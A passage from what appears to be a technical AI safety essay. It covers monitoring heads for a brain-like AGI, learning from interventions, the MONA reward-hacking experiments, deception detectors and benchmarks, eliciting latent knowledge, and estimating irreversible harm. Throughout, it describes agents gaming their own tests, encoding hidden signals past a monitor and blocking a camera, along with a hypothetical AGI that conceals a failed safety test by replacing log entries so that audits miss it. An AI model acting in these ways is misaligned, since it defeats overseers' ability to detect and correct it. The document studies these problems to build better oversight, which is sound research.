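Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and the agent had an incentive to do this because dying at the right moment let it replay the level for more points. An early Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which the Blocker did not classify as a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001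 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Because the agent was learning while the Blocker restricted it, it was in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, a pressure that a silent head would not create.

The labour cost depends mainly on how rare the catastrophes are. For Pong, Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes

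which comes to about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. An AGI that rarely does anything objectionable would present the same difficulty, and its overseers would probably need far longer than 0.8 seconds to judge a plan.

More recent work applies learning from interventions to physical machines, as in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), people in most such systems still have to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. RLIF, an earlier method, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so it can learn from when a person steps in even if the correction is poor. In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent does the watching, deciding and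 correcting. It learns alongside the robot's policy, with human takeover kept as a backstop. Deciding when to step in is close to predicting when a person would, though this agent acts on its decision, which a monitoring head need not do.

For *Trial without Error*, the researchers chose only catastrophes that a person could recognise and avert at the last moment, without any skill at the game. An AGI's overseer will often have to judge plans whose harm is much harder to recognise.

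### Noticed harm and unnoticed harm

Call a plan bad if the overseer would object to it after understanding it fully. Ignoring mistaken objections for the moment, the probability that a head learns to predict is roughly

P(disapproval) = P(bad) × P(noticed | bad)

where the last term is the probability that the overseer notices the problem, given that there is one.

Suppose the AGI with the failed safety test sends its designers only the second result. If it leaves the first result in a shared log, overseers notice 60% of the time. If it conceals the omission by replacing the log entry, they notice only 5% of the time. Both plans are certainly bad, so P(bad) is 1 and the head's correct readings are 0.60 and 0.05. If the AGI carries out each plan 100 times, overseers object 60 times to the first and 5 times to the second, which matches the head's predictions and leaves its learning algorithm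 no error to correct.

Suppose the designers set an alarm at 20%, and every alarm leads to a review that uncovers the problem. The alarm catches all 100 uses of the open plan, including the 40 that overseers would have missed, so the head helps by making up for lapses of attention. But the alarm catches none of the concealed ones, and 95 of those go through.

Lowering the alarm threshold to 4% would catch both plans. It would also flag any harmless job that overseers mistakenly stop 5% of the time. No threshold can separate that job from the concealed plan, because the correct reading for both is 5%.

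A less accurate head might work better here. If the two plans were equally common and nothing in the head's inputs distinguished them, the head would learn to predict the average, 0.325, and both plans would trigger the alarm. This is another reason to limit a head's inputs, if designers can find the latent variables that reveal concealment.

Human social instincts may depend on attention in a similar way. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes describes an "Approval Reward" in the brain, which makes a person feel good when someone else seems pleased with them. He says it is strongest when the two people are paying attention to each other.

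### Labels for harm that overseers miss

Designers could give overseers more information to label the training examples. If the overseers can compare the shared log with a protected copy, they might notice the concealed plan 70% of the time, and the correct reading would rise from 0.05 to 0.70. The extra checking takes a lot of work, but the designers need it only for the training examples. Afterwards, the head can predict what a well-informed overseer would think, even when the actual overseer has only the report.

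This fails if the extra information doesn't include the evidence. An overseer with a perfect copy of the log will still miss that the AGI adjusted a sensor before the test began. Better labels also won't help much if the world-model doesn't represent the difference between the concealed plan and honest work.

Delayed audits can find things that no overseer could see at the time. Suppose auditors examine one job in ten, chosen at random, and find 80% of the problems that overseers missed. If the head trains only on audited jobs, the correct reading for the concealed plan is

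0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81

If the designers instead train it on every job and count the unaudited ones as clean unless an overseer objected, the reading is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.126

which is below the 20% alarm. The audits are identical in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how the designers treat jobs that nobody checked.

Which jobs are audited also matters. If auditors investigate only when the head raises an alarm, they never examine the concealed plan, and the head is never trained on it. Audits are also slow. The AGI may carry out the same plan many times before the first result comes back, and by then its world-model may have changed so much that a stored copy of the original thought is a poor training example. If the harm is irreversible, an audit can help only with later cases.

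Designers could also add a second head that predicts P(noticed | bad), the chance that an overseer would notice a problem if there were one. In principle, dividing the first head's reading by the second's would recover P(bad). The open plan gives 0.60 / 0.60 = 1 and the concealed plan gives 0.05 / 0.05 = 1, so the alarm would catch both.

The division magnifies small errors. If the second head outputs 0.10 for the concealed plan instead of 0.05, the estimate of P(bad) falls by half. If overseers mistakenly object to 1% of harmless jobs, a harmless job that is equally hard to check gets an estimate of 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20, enough to set off the alarm. The second head also needs training examples of problems that overseers missed. These have to come from audits or from bad plans that designers plant as tests, and planted plans may be easier to spot than the ones an AGI would think of.

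It would be safer to use the second head to decide where to focus audits. When its reading is low, the designers can infer very little from a lack of objections, so they could send more auditors to those jobs while keeping some random audits. Many harmless jobs are also hard to check, and auditors would spend much of their time on them. This head would also need a silent output and a stop-gradient, since an AGI could use a forecast of what overseers miss to evade oversight.

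### Approval before and after results

An overseer can judge a plan on its merits before the AGI carries it out, or wait for the results. Most overseers would reject a proposal to report only the second test result. But if they wait, they may see a passed test and a project finished on time, and approve. Judging a plan in advance requires an accurate description of it, though, and the AGI may write that description.

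Waiting to see a plan's results before judging it helps when a good plan looks bad. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. A head trained to predict whether an overseer would disapprove before seeing the results would probably have raised an alarm.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied what happens when each kind of approval trains an agent. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. An ordinary reinforcement learner also counts later rewards, so it can learn to do something now that makes cheating possible later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only

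r₁ + A

where r₁ is the reward for the current action and A is the overseer's estimate, made without observing the results, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to take useful preparatory steps, but training gives it no reason to take one whose benefit the overseer can't foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both. Two settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two steps per task:

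- **Writing code.** The agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which it had to get past its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.
- **Loan applications.** The agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer 100% of the time, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to pass on nationality through the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as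 possible without using nationality.
- **Blocks and a camera.** In a simple grid world, the agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, minus 0.01 per step. A camera ended the game once it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to put one block in front of the camera and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block and left the camera alone.

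The loan experiment also shows that a lack of disapproval can be misleading. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both agents' penalties fell below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A head that predicted those penalties would have predicted almost no disapproval for either agent, although one was basing its decisions on nationality. The researchers found this by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications and checking whether the decision changed.

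They then made approval depend on results. A frozen copy of a model made a decision based on each loan summary, and the quality of that decision became the approval score. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, even though it still maximised only its immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results.

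Their warning also applies to better-informed overseers. If the overseer asked a prediction market to estimate each summary's value, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that anything was wrong. The overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. So designers who have experts label plans should ask them whether a plan is acceptable, as well as whether it will succeed.

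Farquhar and colleagues built these small experiments to make reward hacking likely, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems. It can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it would probably stop an agent from learning moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

The danger they found comes from training the agent on its results. A silent head behind a stop-gradient doesn't train the agent, so it can learn from audits and other late evidence without rewarding the agent for fooling the auditors. This suggests training the agent on judgements made in advance and using audit findings to train only the head. The separation would end if designers began to penalise plans that get a high reading from the head.

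Whether MONA would work on a brain-like AGI is less clear. In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes rejects it mainly because he expects it to limit what the AGI can do. He also worries that an AGI trained this way could acquire long-term desires by accident. One commenter replied that an agent should want to seize power secretly only if it would benefit within the period its rewards cover, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that brain-like planning has no such limit, because people judge a plan by imagining where it leads. His ten-year-old son, for example, has a 30-year career plan.

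## Predicting deception

No sensor records deception the way a stop button records an objection. Suppose the AGI with the failed safety test sends its designers a report that covers only the second test. The designers can have the full report and still not know whether the AGI deceived them, because that depends on what it believed about the tests and what it wanted them to think. Someone must already know this to label the report as a training example, but the designers want the head because they lack that knowledge.

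### What counts as deception

Researchers at Google DeepMind examined this difficulty for language models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. Several other things can look much the same on paper:

- Falsehood: the AGI writes that the system passed its first test, when it failed. The statement is false whatever the AGI believed.
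- Error: the AGI misread the log and sincerely believes that the system passed.
- Role-play: the designers are rehearsing for an audit and ask the AGI to play a dishonest contractor. In that role it claims that the system passed, and everyone knows it is a game.
- Concealment: the AGI leaves a supplier's confidential prices out of the report and marks the gap. The designers learn less, but they don't come to believe anything false.
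- Deception: the AGI reports only the second result so that the designers will think the system is safe and approve the project.

A deceptive report may contain no false sentences. For example, the AGI could truthfully write "The system passed its safety test on Tuesday" and leave out that it failed another test. Researchers in this field usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector would miss this report. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and applying the lie detector to the answers. If the designers ask whether any test failed, the AGI has to admit the failure, lie, or avoid the question.

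Behaviour may reliably mislead others without any intention to mislead. A stick insect's shape fools predators. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues want to detect the poker player's kind of deception, and they suggest distinguishing it from habit by changing what the other party believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit. Similarly, designers could let the AGI know that they have already seen the first result. An AGI that was omitting the result to mislead them would then have no reason to omit it, while one that had merely learned that short reports get good ratings would probably still leave it out.

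In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent learned to hint at an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which the monitor did not catch. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the agent acquired a reflex for describing some nationalities harshly than that it planned to hide anything, and they are unsure whether a deception detector should respond. Such a reflex might give a monitoring head nothing to detect, because the agent need not be thinking about what the monitor believes.

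People usually infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior and goals, which works because its drives, such as feeding and fleeing, are fairly well known. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers don't know a language model's beliefs or goals with any confidence. The designers of a brain-like AGI would still have to infer its beliefs, but they might know its goals somewhat better, because they would write its innate drives and could add heads that show how much each drive contributes to a plan.

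### Lies that overseers catch

The most obvious training examples are cases where somebody catches the AGI deceiving people. The labels would often be accurate, because the AGI's actions can contradict what it said. If it tells its designers that a valve is sound and then quietly orders a replacement, they have a strong reason to think it didn't believe what it told them.

Deception that investigators miss would be labelled honest in the training data. Suppose the AGI writes 1,000 reports, of which 40 are deceptive, and investigators catch 10. The other 30 go into the training data as honest. Only about 3% of the 990 "honest" labels are wrong, so the data would look clean in a spot check. But three quarters of the deceptive reports are mislabelled, and those are the ones the AGI hid best. The head would learn to treat well-hidden deception as acceptable, as it would with jobs that nobody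 audits.

Byrnes says labelling an AGI's own actions has the same problem, because designers have no good way to distinguish "the AGI said something dishonest" from "the AGI got caught saying something dishonest". He also calls the method scary because the AGI has to act before anyone can label its actions, and some of them might be dangerous.

### Staged situations

Designers could instead create situations in which they already know the truth. They might plant a failed result in the log, confirm that the AGI has read it, and offer a reward for finishing on time. If the AGI then reports that every test passed, they can label the report as deceptive even if no ordinary overseer would have caught it. This avoids the worst fault of relying on caught lies, but the label is only correct if the designers are right about what the AGI believed and intended.

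Language-model researchers have tried this on a large scale. In 2025 Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of language-model replies, each labelled as honest or as a lie. In one part of the collection, the prompt tells the model to deceive. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which trains detectors on this data, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. Other parts don't rely on a direct instruction. In the "convincing game", a model claims the opposite of its established self-description. In the "harm pressure" settings, a correct answer would help somebody do harm. Liars' Bench also includes two types of model that Kretschmar and colleagues built from four openly available models and trained to behave deceptively. One type acts as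 if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it, and the other does worse on a quiz when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

The labelling rule assumes that a model believes the same thing in both contexts, but a prompt may change the belief. Smith and colleagues used a prompt modelled on the convincing game to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, which was not the case when a prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, and it would be wrong to label it a lie.

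A model may also treat a scenario as fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who must decide what to tell the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It isn't clear that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since a person writing such a scene as fiction would not be.

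The harm-pressure settings can produce behavior closer to disobedience than deception. In an early version, a user demands a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question and says the correct answer will let them build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between refusing and following the formatting instruction. A model that meant to deceive the user would have had no reason to explain. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompt less heavy-handed.

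Some labels may also be wrong because the answer key used to assign them contains errors. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked one harm-pressure setting for Llama 3.3 70B. They asked another model, which doesn't refuse dangerous questions, whether it agreed with the official answers. It disagreed in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The questions came from an existing exam on hazardous knowledge, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that about a third of its answer key may be wrong or ambiguous. A correct answer to such a question can be labelled a lie. The checking model makes mistakes too, so these figures are only estimates, and Cooney and colleagues don't know how much the errors affect published results. Existing lie detectors did little better than chance in many parts of Liars' Bench, but labels like these make it hard to tell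 how much of that failure is due to the detectors.

### Making sure that a model believes otherwise

A model trained to make a false claim isn't necessarily lying. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might have just learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive or hide something. They found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

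They then trained 13 new models that write out their reasoning before answering, and discarded any of these models' responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. One model reasons that its user is a woman and translates "I went" into French with a feminine ending, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. To test whether the models applied the belief beyond their training examples, Cooney and colleagues wrote new questions where the user's gender would matter. Models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. The comparable model from Liars' Bench, which its creators had also tested for the belief, did so in 49%. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because some questions have good answers that ignore gender.

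This method is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first detect its real belief by some other means. Their collection can therefore contain only lies that somebody can already detect, and the lies that matter most to an overseer may not be among them. Smith and colleagues also warn that when labels come from a model's written reasoning, any deception the model doesn't put into words is labelled honest. This problem would be especially likely with a brain-like AGI, since many of its thoughts might never be put into words.

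Designers also cannot simply rely on confessions, because models sometimes confess falsely. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it. It confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Researchers can make labelling easier by changing the definition of a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even if the model is playing a character, on the grounds that a user sees the same false content either way. The paper uses 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions both as assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The labels are easy to check because the researchers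 kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly. But a monitoring head trained on this definition would raise an alarm when the AGI played a dishonest contractor in a rehearsal with its designers.

Their data also had a flaw that staged situations for an AGI would probably share. Every false answer followed a prompt that assigned a character, and every true one followed the standard assistant prompt, so a detector could get a perfect score by reading only the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a version that places both answers after the same character prompt. They found that many existing detectors had learned to recognise things that accompany truth in their training data, such as whether the model was following instructions. If designers offer the AGI a reward for lying in every deceptive example and in none of the honest ones, the head may learn to recognise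 the reward instead of the deception. The designers would need examples of the AGI staying honest even when offered a reward for lying, and the AGI must not have worked out that it is being tested.

A head trained on simple staged lies might still recognise strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't claim it would fail, but they object that nobody could currently test it, because that would require reliably labelled examples of strategic deception. They think detectors are worth developing, but a company would want evidence that a detector works before pausing an expensive project because of its reading.

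### Annotated videos and the first-person problem

Deception between people is easier to label than deception by the AGI itself. Byrnes suggests showing the AGI a large number of YouTube videos while people mark the moments when each head should be active. In a scripted film, the audience often knows what a character believes and intends. If Alice hides a letter and tells Bob that it never arrived, annotators can label the scene with confidence, and the AGI doesn't have to deceive anyone. The designers would then freeze the heads and put the AGI to work, perhaps returning to the videos occasionally as its world-model changes.

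Byrnes calls the drawback the first-person problem. The designers want to know when the AGI itself intends to deceive, but the videos show Alice deceiving Bob. The labels would train the head away from this goal, because a head that responded only to the AGI's own deception would correctly output 0 during Alice's scene, and its learning algorithm would count that as an error. At best, the head will learn a general concept of somebody deceiving somebody, which includes the AGI's own plans. At worst, it will learn something about films, such as that the audience knows something a character doesn't.

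Even the general concept of deception could make a poor alarm. At ten thoughts a second, an AGI would have 864,000 thoughts a day. Suppose one in a thousand is about other people's deception, because part of its job is to check invoices for fraud. Those thoughts would set off 864 alarms a day. If the AGI also spent ten thoughts one day planning to deceive its designers, those would cause just over 1% of that day's alarms.

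Byrnes is mainly concerned about a head that helps to determine valence. Most designers would hope for an AGI that dislikes being deceptive, but he says that one that dislikes *people* being deceptive should be shut off before it escapes human control and kills everyone. Such an AGI could satisfy its preference by controlling what people do. If a silent head confused the two kinds of deception, it would mostly waste reviewers' time.

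Byrnes wants an early AGI to treat harm that it causes as much worse than harm it had nothing to do with, because he expects such an AGI to be cautious and do nothing when in doubt. He has some sympathy with the objection that people would behave better if they cared less about their own part in events, since first-person thinking also leads people to avoid blame and compete for credit. He doesn't think the AGI could easily escape responsibility by delegating, because somebody who builds a robot to rob banks knows they are responsible for the robberies, and so does everyone else.

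He has only tentative solutions. Designers might learn how the world-model represents the AGI itself and then alter its thoughts so that "Alice deceives Bob" becomes "I deceive Bob". They might also learn from human social instincts, which seem to turn an observation about others into a desire of one's own. In his example, a person who notices that all their friends wear green lipstick starts wanting to wear it too. If neither approach works, designers would have to label the AGI's own actions, which carries the dangers he associates with caught lies. He thinks it might be good enough if the AGI ended up wanting both to be honest and not to get caught.

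For monitoring alone, designers could add a head that predicts whether the AGI is about to act on its current thought. This head is easy to train because software can record what the AGI does next. An alarm that required high readings from both this head and the deception head would not go off for most films and fraudulent invoices. It would still go off when the AGI planned to tell an auditor that a supplier had deceived the company, because that plan involves both deception and an action. To distinguish such reports from the AGI's own deception, the deception head has to represent who is deceiving whom. It would probably need at least some staged examples in which the AGI deceives someone, alongside similar ones in which the AGI reports somebody else's deception.

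### Attaching a head to an evoked concept

Another of Byrnes's proposals needs far fewer labels. He imagines a person whose greatest hero says that the moon is wonderful. The person then finds anything connected with the moon more appealing. In his theory, the concept "moon" has gained a high valence, which carries over to every thought that contains it. Designers could do something similar to an AGI by recording which parts of its world-model become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", and then giving that pattern a very high valence. Byrnes calls this the least bad plan he knows of and says he can't predict whether it would turn out well.

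The same procedure could produce a monitoring head instead of a motive. Designers would ask the AGI to think about deception, record what becomes active, and connect a head to that activity, so they wouldn't have to wait for the AGI to deceive anyone.

But the request would also activate neurons that represent hearing the word "deception" and doing what a designer asks. Byrnes concedes that his method might pick out "person saying the words 'human flourishing' in a YouTube video" instead of human flourishing. He would check by studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to. Designers could also present the idea of deception through stories, pictures and several languages, and keep only the activity that all of them share.

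A head attached to exactly the right concept would still have the first-person problem because, like a dictionary head, it wouldn't show who was deceiving whom. Byrnes chose human flourishing as his example partly to avoid this difficulty. To find the activity for "I am being helpful", he says, designers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell that from its actions. The same is true of "I am deceiving my designers". They could ask the AGI to imagine deceiving them, but role-play may not produce the same activity as a real intention. Byrnes also thinks the method requires a concept that the world-model represents as a single unit, whereas "I am misleading my designers about this test" is probably a combination of several concepts.

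The AGI might also never connect its plan with the concept of deception. If it thinks of leaving out the first result as keeping the report short, a head attached to "deception" could fail to activate. Reading other parts of the world-model might help, because the AGI may still predict that the designers will believe something false.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose the AGI's world-model does represent the fact that the system failed its first test. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer.

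Consider a head that should answer the question "Did the system pass its first test?" Overseers provide the labels after looking at the evidence available to them. At least two predictors could fit those labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call one the direct translator, which reports what the world-model represents about the test. They call the other the human simulator, which reports what an overseer would conclude. The two give different answers only when the overseer is wrong:

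| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Overseer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system passed, and the log is accurate | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| The system failed, and the log is accurate | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The system failed, and the AGI replaced the log entry | Failed | Passed | Passed |

Training data with only accurate logs gives no reason to prefer either predictor. If some entries were replaced and fooled the overseer, the human simulator fits the data better, and the learning algorithm counts the direct translator's true answer as an error. More labels from the same overseers would not solve this problem.

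In a brain-like AGI, training might not favour the direct translator, even though reading a fact is usually simpler than simulating a person. The AGI has to predict how its overseers will behave, so its world-model probably already contains a latent variable for what they will believe. A head could read that variable as easily as the one for the test result.

Staged situations provide a better answer. If the designers replace the log entry themselves, they can label the example "failed" even though an ordinary overseer would say "passed". Such labels rule out a head that simulates ordinary overseers. But a head that simulates the better-informed designers would still fit every label, and its predictions would be wrong as soon as the AGI fooled the designers too.

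Yoshua Bengio, a prominent machine-learning researcher, proposes to weaken the problem instead of solving it. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes a "Scientist AI", a predictor that would understand the world without having goals. It would estimate

P(Y | X, D)

which is the probability that a statement Y is true, given the context X and all the training data D. Y can be any statement in ordinary language, including one about something that nobody has observed directly.

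The training data would go through a process Bengio calls truthification. A proven theorem enters the data as "X is true". A tweet, or a claim in a scientific paper, enters as "someone wrote X", which is true even if X is false. People can then ask the predictor whether X is true or what a person would say about X. Those questions correspond closely to the direct translator and the human simulator, so the scheme lets people specify which answer they want.

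The predictor would classify each statement as true, false or unknown. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, its confident answers would be correct, and at worst it would answer "unknown" about something it had worked out. He therefore says this is enough for safety, though not a complete solution to ELK, provided people block any action that the predictor can't confidently call safe. Future harm is uncertain, so people would ask the predictor about its probability instead. For example, the statement "The probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95" is either true or false, given the data.

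The guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. It also depends on learning from statements that are certainly true, and Bengio admits there won't be many. To make up for this, he would have the predictor explain why people wrote what they did, using possible causes such as "X is true" or "the author had a certain intention". That might teach it a lot about human deception. An AGI's intentions are harder to learn about, because people can supply hardly any certain facts about them. Bengio also can't completely rule out that the predictor's statements will drift from their ordinary meanings, and he suggests developing tests for this.

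Bengio's scheme doesn't fit easily inside a brain-like AGI, because the predictor must have no two-way interaction with the world during training, and a brain-like AGI learns by acting. Designers would probably have to build the predictor as a separate system that observes the AGI. It would have to infer the AGI's intentions from its behaviour, or learn to interpret internal activity that nobody has described in words. If designers checked each plan for deception and the predictor always returned "unknown", Bengio's rule would require them to block every plan.

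## Predicting irreversible harm

A head that forecasts irreversible harm has to predict both whether anyone can undo a change and whether the change is harmful. Reversibility is partly a physical fact, which designers can test by trying to undo the change, but whether a change is harmful is a judgement about what matters, which people have to supply.

Nobody can restore a broken vase to exactly what it was, but breaking it is a loss only if somebody wanted it, so a potter who smashes a flawed vase harms no one.

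Whether deleting a backup is irreversible depends on what other copies exist. Suppose the AGI that failed the safety test deletes a backup of the first test's log to free disk space. Anyone can make another copy in seconds if the original log still exists, but if it is gone, the same command permanently destroys the evidence.

If the AGI publishes a secret, it can take the page down a minute later and restore every file on the server, but the people who read the page will still know the secret. Whether that is harmful depends on the secret, which might be a patient's diagnosis or a defect that a manufacturer was hiding.

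A monitoring head that predicts only whether an outcome is irreversible would flag the destruction of a nerve gas stockpile, which is beneficial, but would not flag a harmful week-long power cut that an engineer could end by closing a switch.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, give reversibility an exact definition. The degree of reversibility of an action a in a situation s is

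φ_K(s, a) = the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to s within K steps of taking a

It is 1 if some way of acting always leads back and 0 if none ever does. Designers have to choose K and decide which differences between situations to ignore. If they ignored none, every real action would count as irreversible, because time would have passed. Even the physical half of the question therefore involves some judgement.

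### Too few examples

Designers can train a head to predict disapproval by recording when an overseer presses stop, but they can't wait for disasters to train a head to predict irreversible harm. The worst outcomes are rare, they may take years to appear, and nobody should cause one just to collect training examples. If the training data contains no disasters, a head that always outputs 0 fits it perfectly.

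A clean record is also weak evidence that the AGI is safe. If it completes 3,000 test episodes without causing irreversible harm, the designers can be 95% confident only that the rate of such harm is below about 0.1% per episode. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean record would still be (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit after n episodes without an event at roughly 3/n. An AGI that did 1,000 jobs a day at a rate of 0.1% would cause one irreversible harm a day on average. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the designers would need about three million clean episodes.

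Even then, the limit applies only to conditions like those they tested. They would learn very little from 3,000 episodes on a closed network about the AGI's first day with access to a bank account.

### Simulated failures and attempts to go back

A simulated robot can break ten thousand vases without doing any real damage, and the labels are exact because the program tracks every fragment. But the head also learns the simulation's errors. Engineers know the physics of falling vases fairly well, but a simulation of how customers respond to a leaked secret would be mostly guesswork.

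Designers could train a head for irreversibility alone by letting the agent make a change and then try to undo it. Success would show that the change was reversible, but failure wouldn't show that it was irreversible, because the agent may lack the skill to undo it, as with a robot that can't pick up a cup it has dropped. Designers could also run these trials only on things they are willing to lose, so they would have to hope that a head trained on worthless files generalises to valuable ones.

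Robotics researchers have a practical reason to work on predicting irreversibility, because otherwise a person has to reset the robot after each attempt. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes agents that learn a forward policy to do the task and a backward policy to return to earlier states. Its own method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, which helps determine when the agent should ask a person for help. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning without resets, treats reversibility as a separate axis.

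### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn and colleagues train a network to detect irreversible changes without human labels. They take two observations from a recorded run, no more than a fixed number of steps apart, shuffle them, and train the network to predict which came first. The correct answer is known from the recording. If the network is very confident about the order, they treat the change as irreversible. It can learn to be confident about a whole vase and a broken one, because an agent never sees the broken vase first, but not about an open door and a closed one, because the agent sees them in either order about equally often.

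Let φ̄ be the estimated probability that the original situation comes after the changed one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, for an exact estimate,

φ̄ ≥ φ_π / 2

where φ_π is the probability that the agent will return if it goes on behaving as it does now. The 2 is there because a situation that the agent always returns to occurs both before and after the change. If φ̄ is 0.05, the chance of a return is at most 0.10.

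That result covers only the agent's current behaviour. An agent that could go back but never does would produce the same data as one that can't. To draw conclusions about all policies, the researchers assume that the agent takes every available action with probability at least ρ. For an action that the agent can reverse in K steps, φ̄ is then at least ρᴷ/2. This lower limit is too small to be useful when K is large. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one of their examples takes at least 17 moves to undo. For an agent that picks one of four moves at random, the lower limit is about 3 in 100 billion, which no realistic amount of data could distinguish from zero.

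The method did better in practice than this limit suggests. Its estimates in Sokoban closely matched the truth, and an agent with a penalty for irreversible moves consistently solved all 1,000 levels. Another test involved balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 50,000 steps. The researchers trained the order network on random runs averaging 20 steps, then used it to reject the less reversible actions of an agent that otherwise moved at random. They describe its scores as "seemingly infinite", while two standard learning agents reached at most 1,152 and 2,801. In a small world called Turf, grass turns brown if the agent steps on it. An agent with the same kind of filter learned to reach its goal there without spoiling any grass, even during training, though it learned more slowly.

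Turf was a convenient test because the only irreversible change was also the unwanted one. If the agent's job had been to mow the lawn, the filter would have flagged every step.

The network can also mistake a habitual order of actions for an irreversible one. If an AGI always files a report before sending an invoice, the order alone would suggest that it can't send the invoice first. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents that are still learning and act somewhat randomly, but few designers would want an AGI to act randomly when it has access to a bank account. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the fixed time window misses ways of undoing an action that take longer, and that a single threshold doesn't suit every situation. It instead uses a running estimate of reversibility, with an adjustable time horizon and an explicit rollback operation.

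How well a monitoring head worked would depend heavily on its inputs. A network with access to the date in the world-model could put every pair of states in the correct order without learning anything about reversibility. A network that received data only about the server would classify publishing a secret as reversible, because the page is offline both before it is published and after it is taken down. To recognize the harm as irreversible, the network would need the latent variables that represent what people know.

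### Counting lost options

Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, measures what an agent could still achieve after an action. Designers choose some auxiliary goals that the agent isn't actually pursuing. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at that goal after taking action a in situation s. In its basic form, the penalty is

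|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. Each Q is a general value function, so designers could use one monitoring head per goal.

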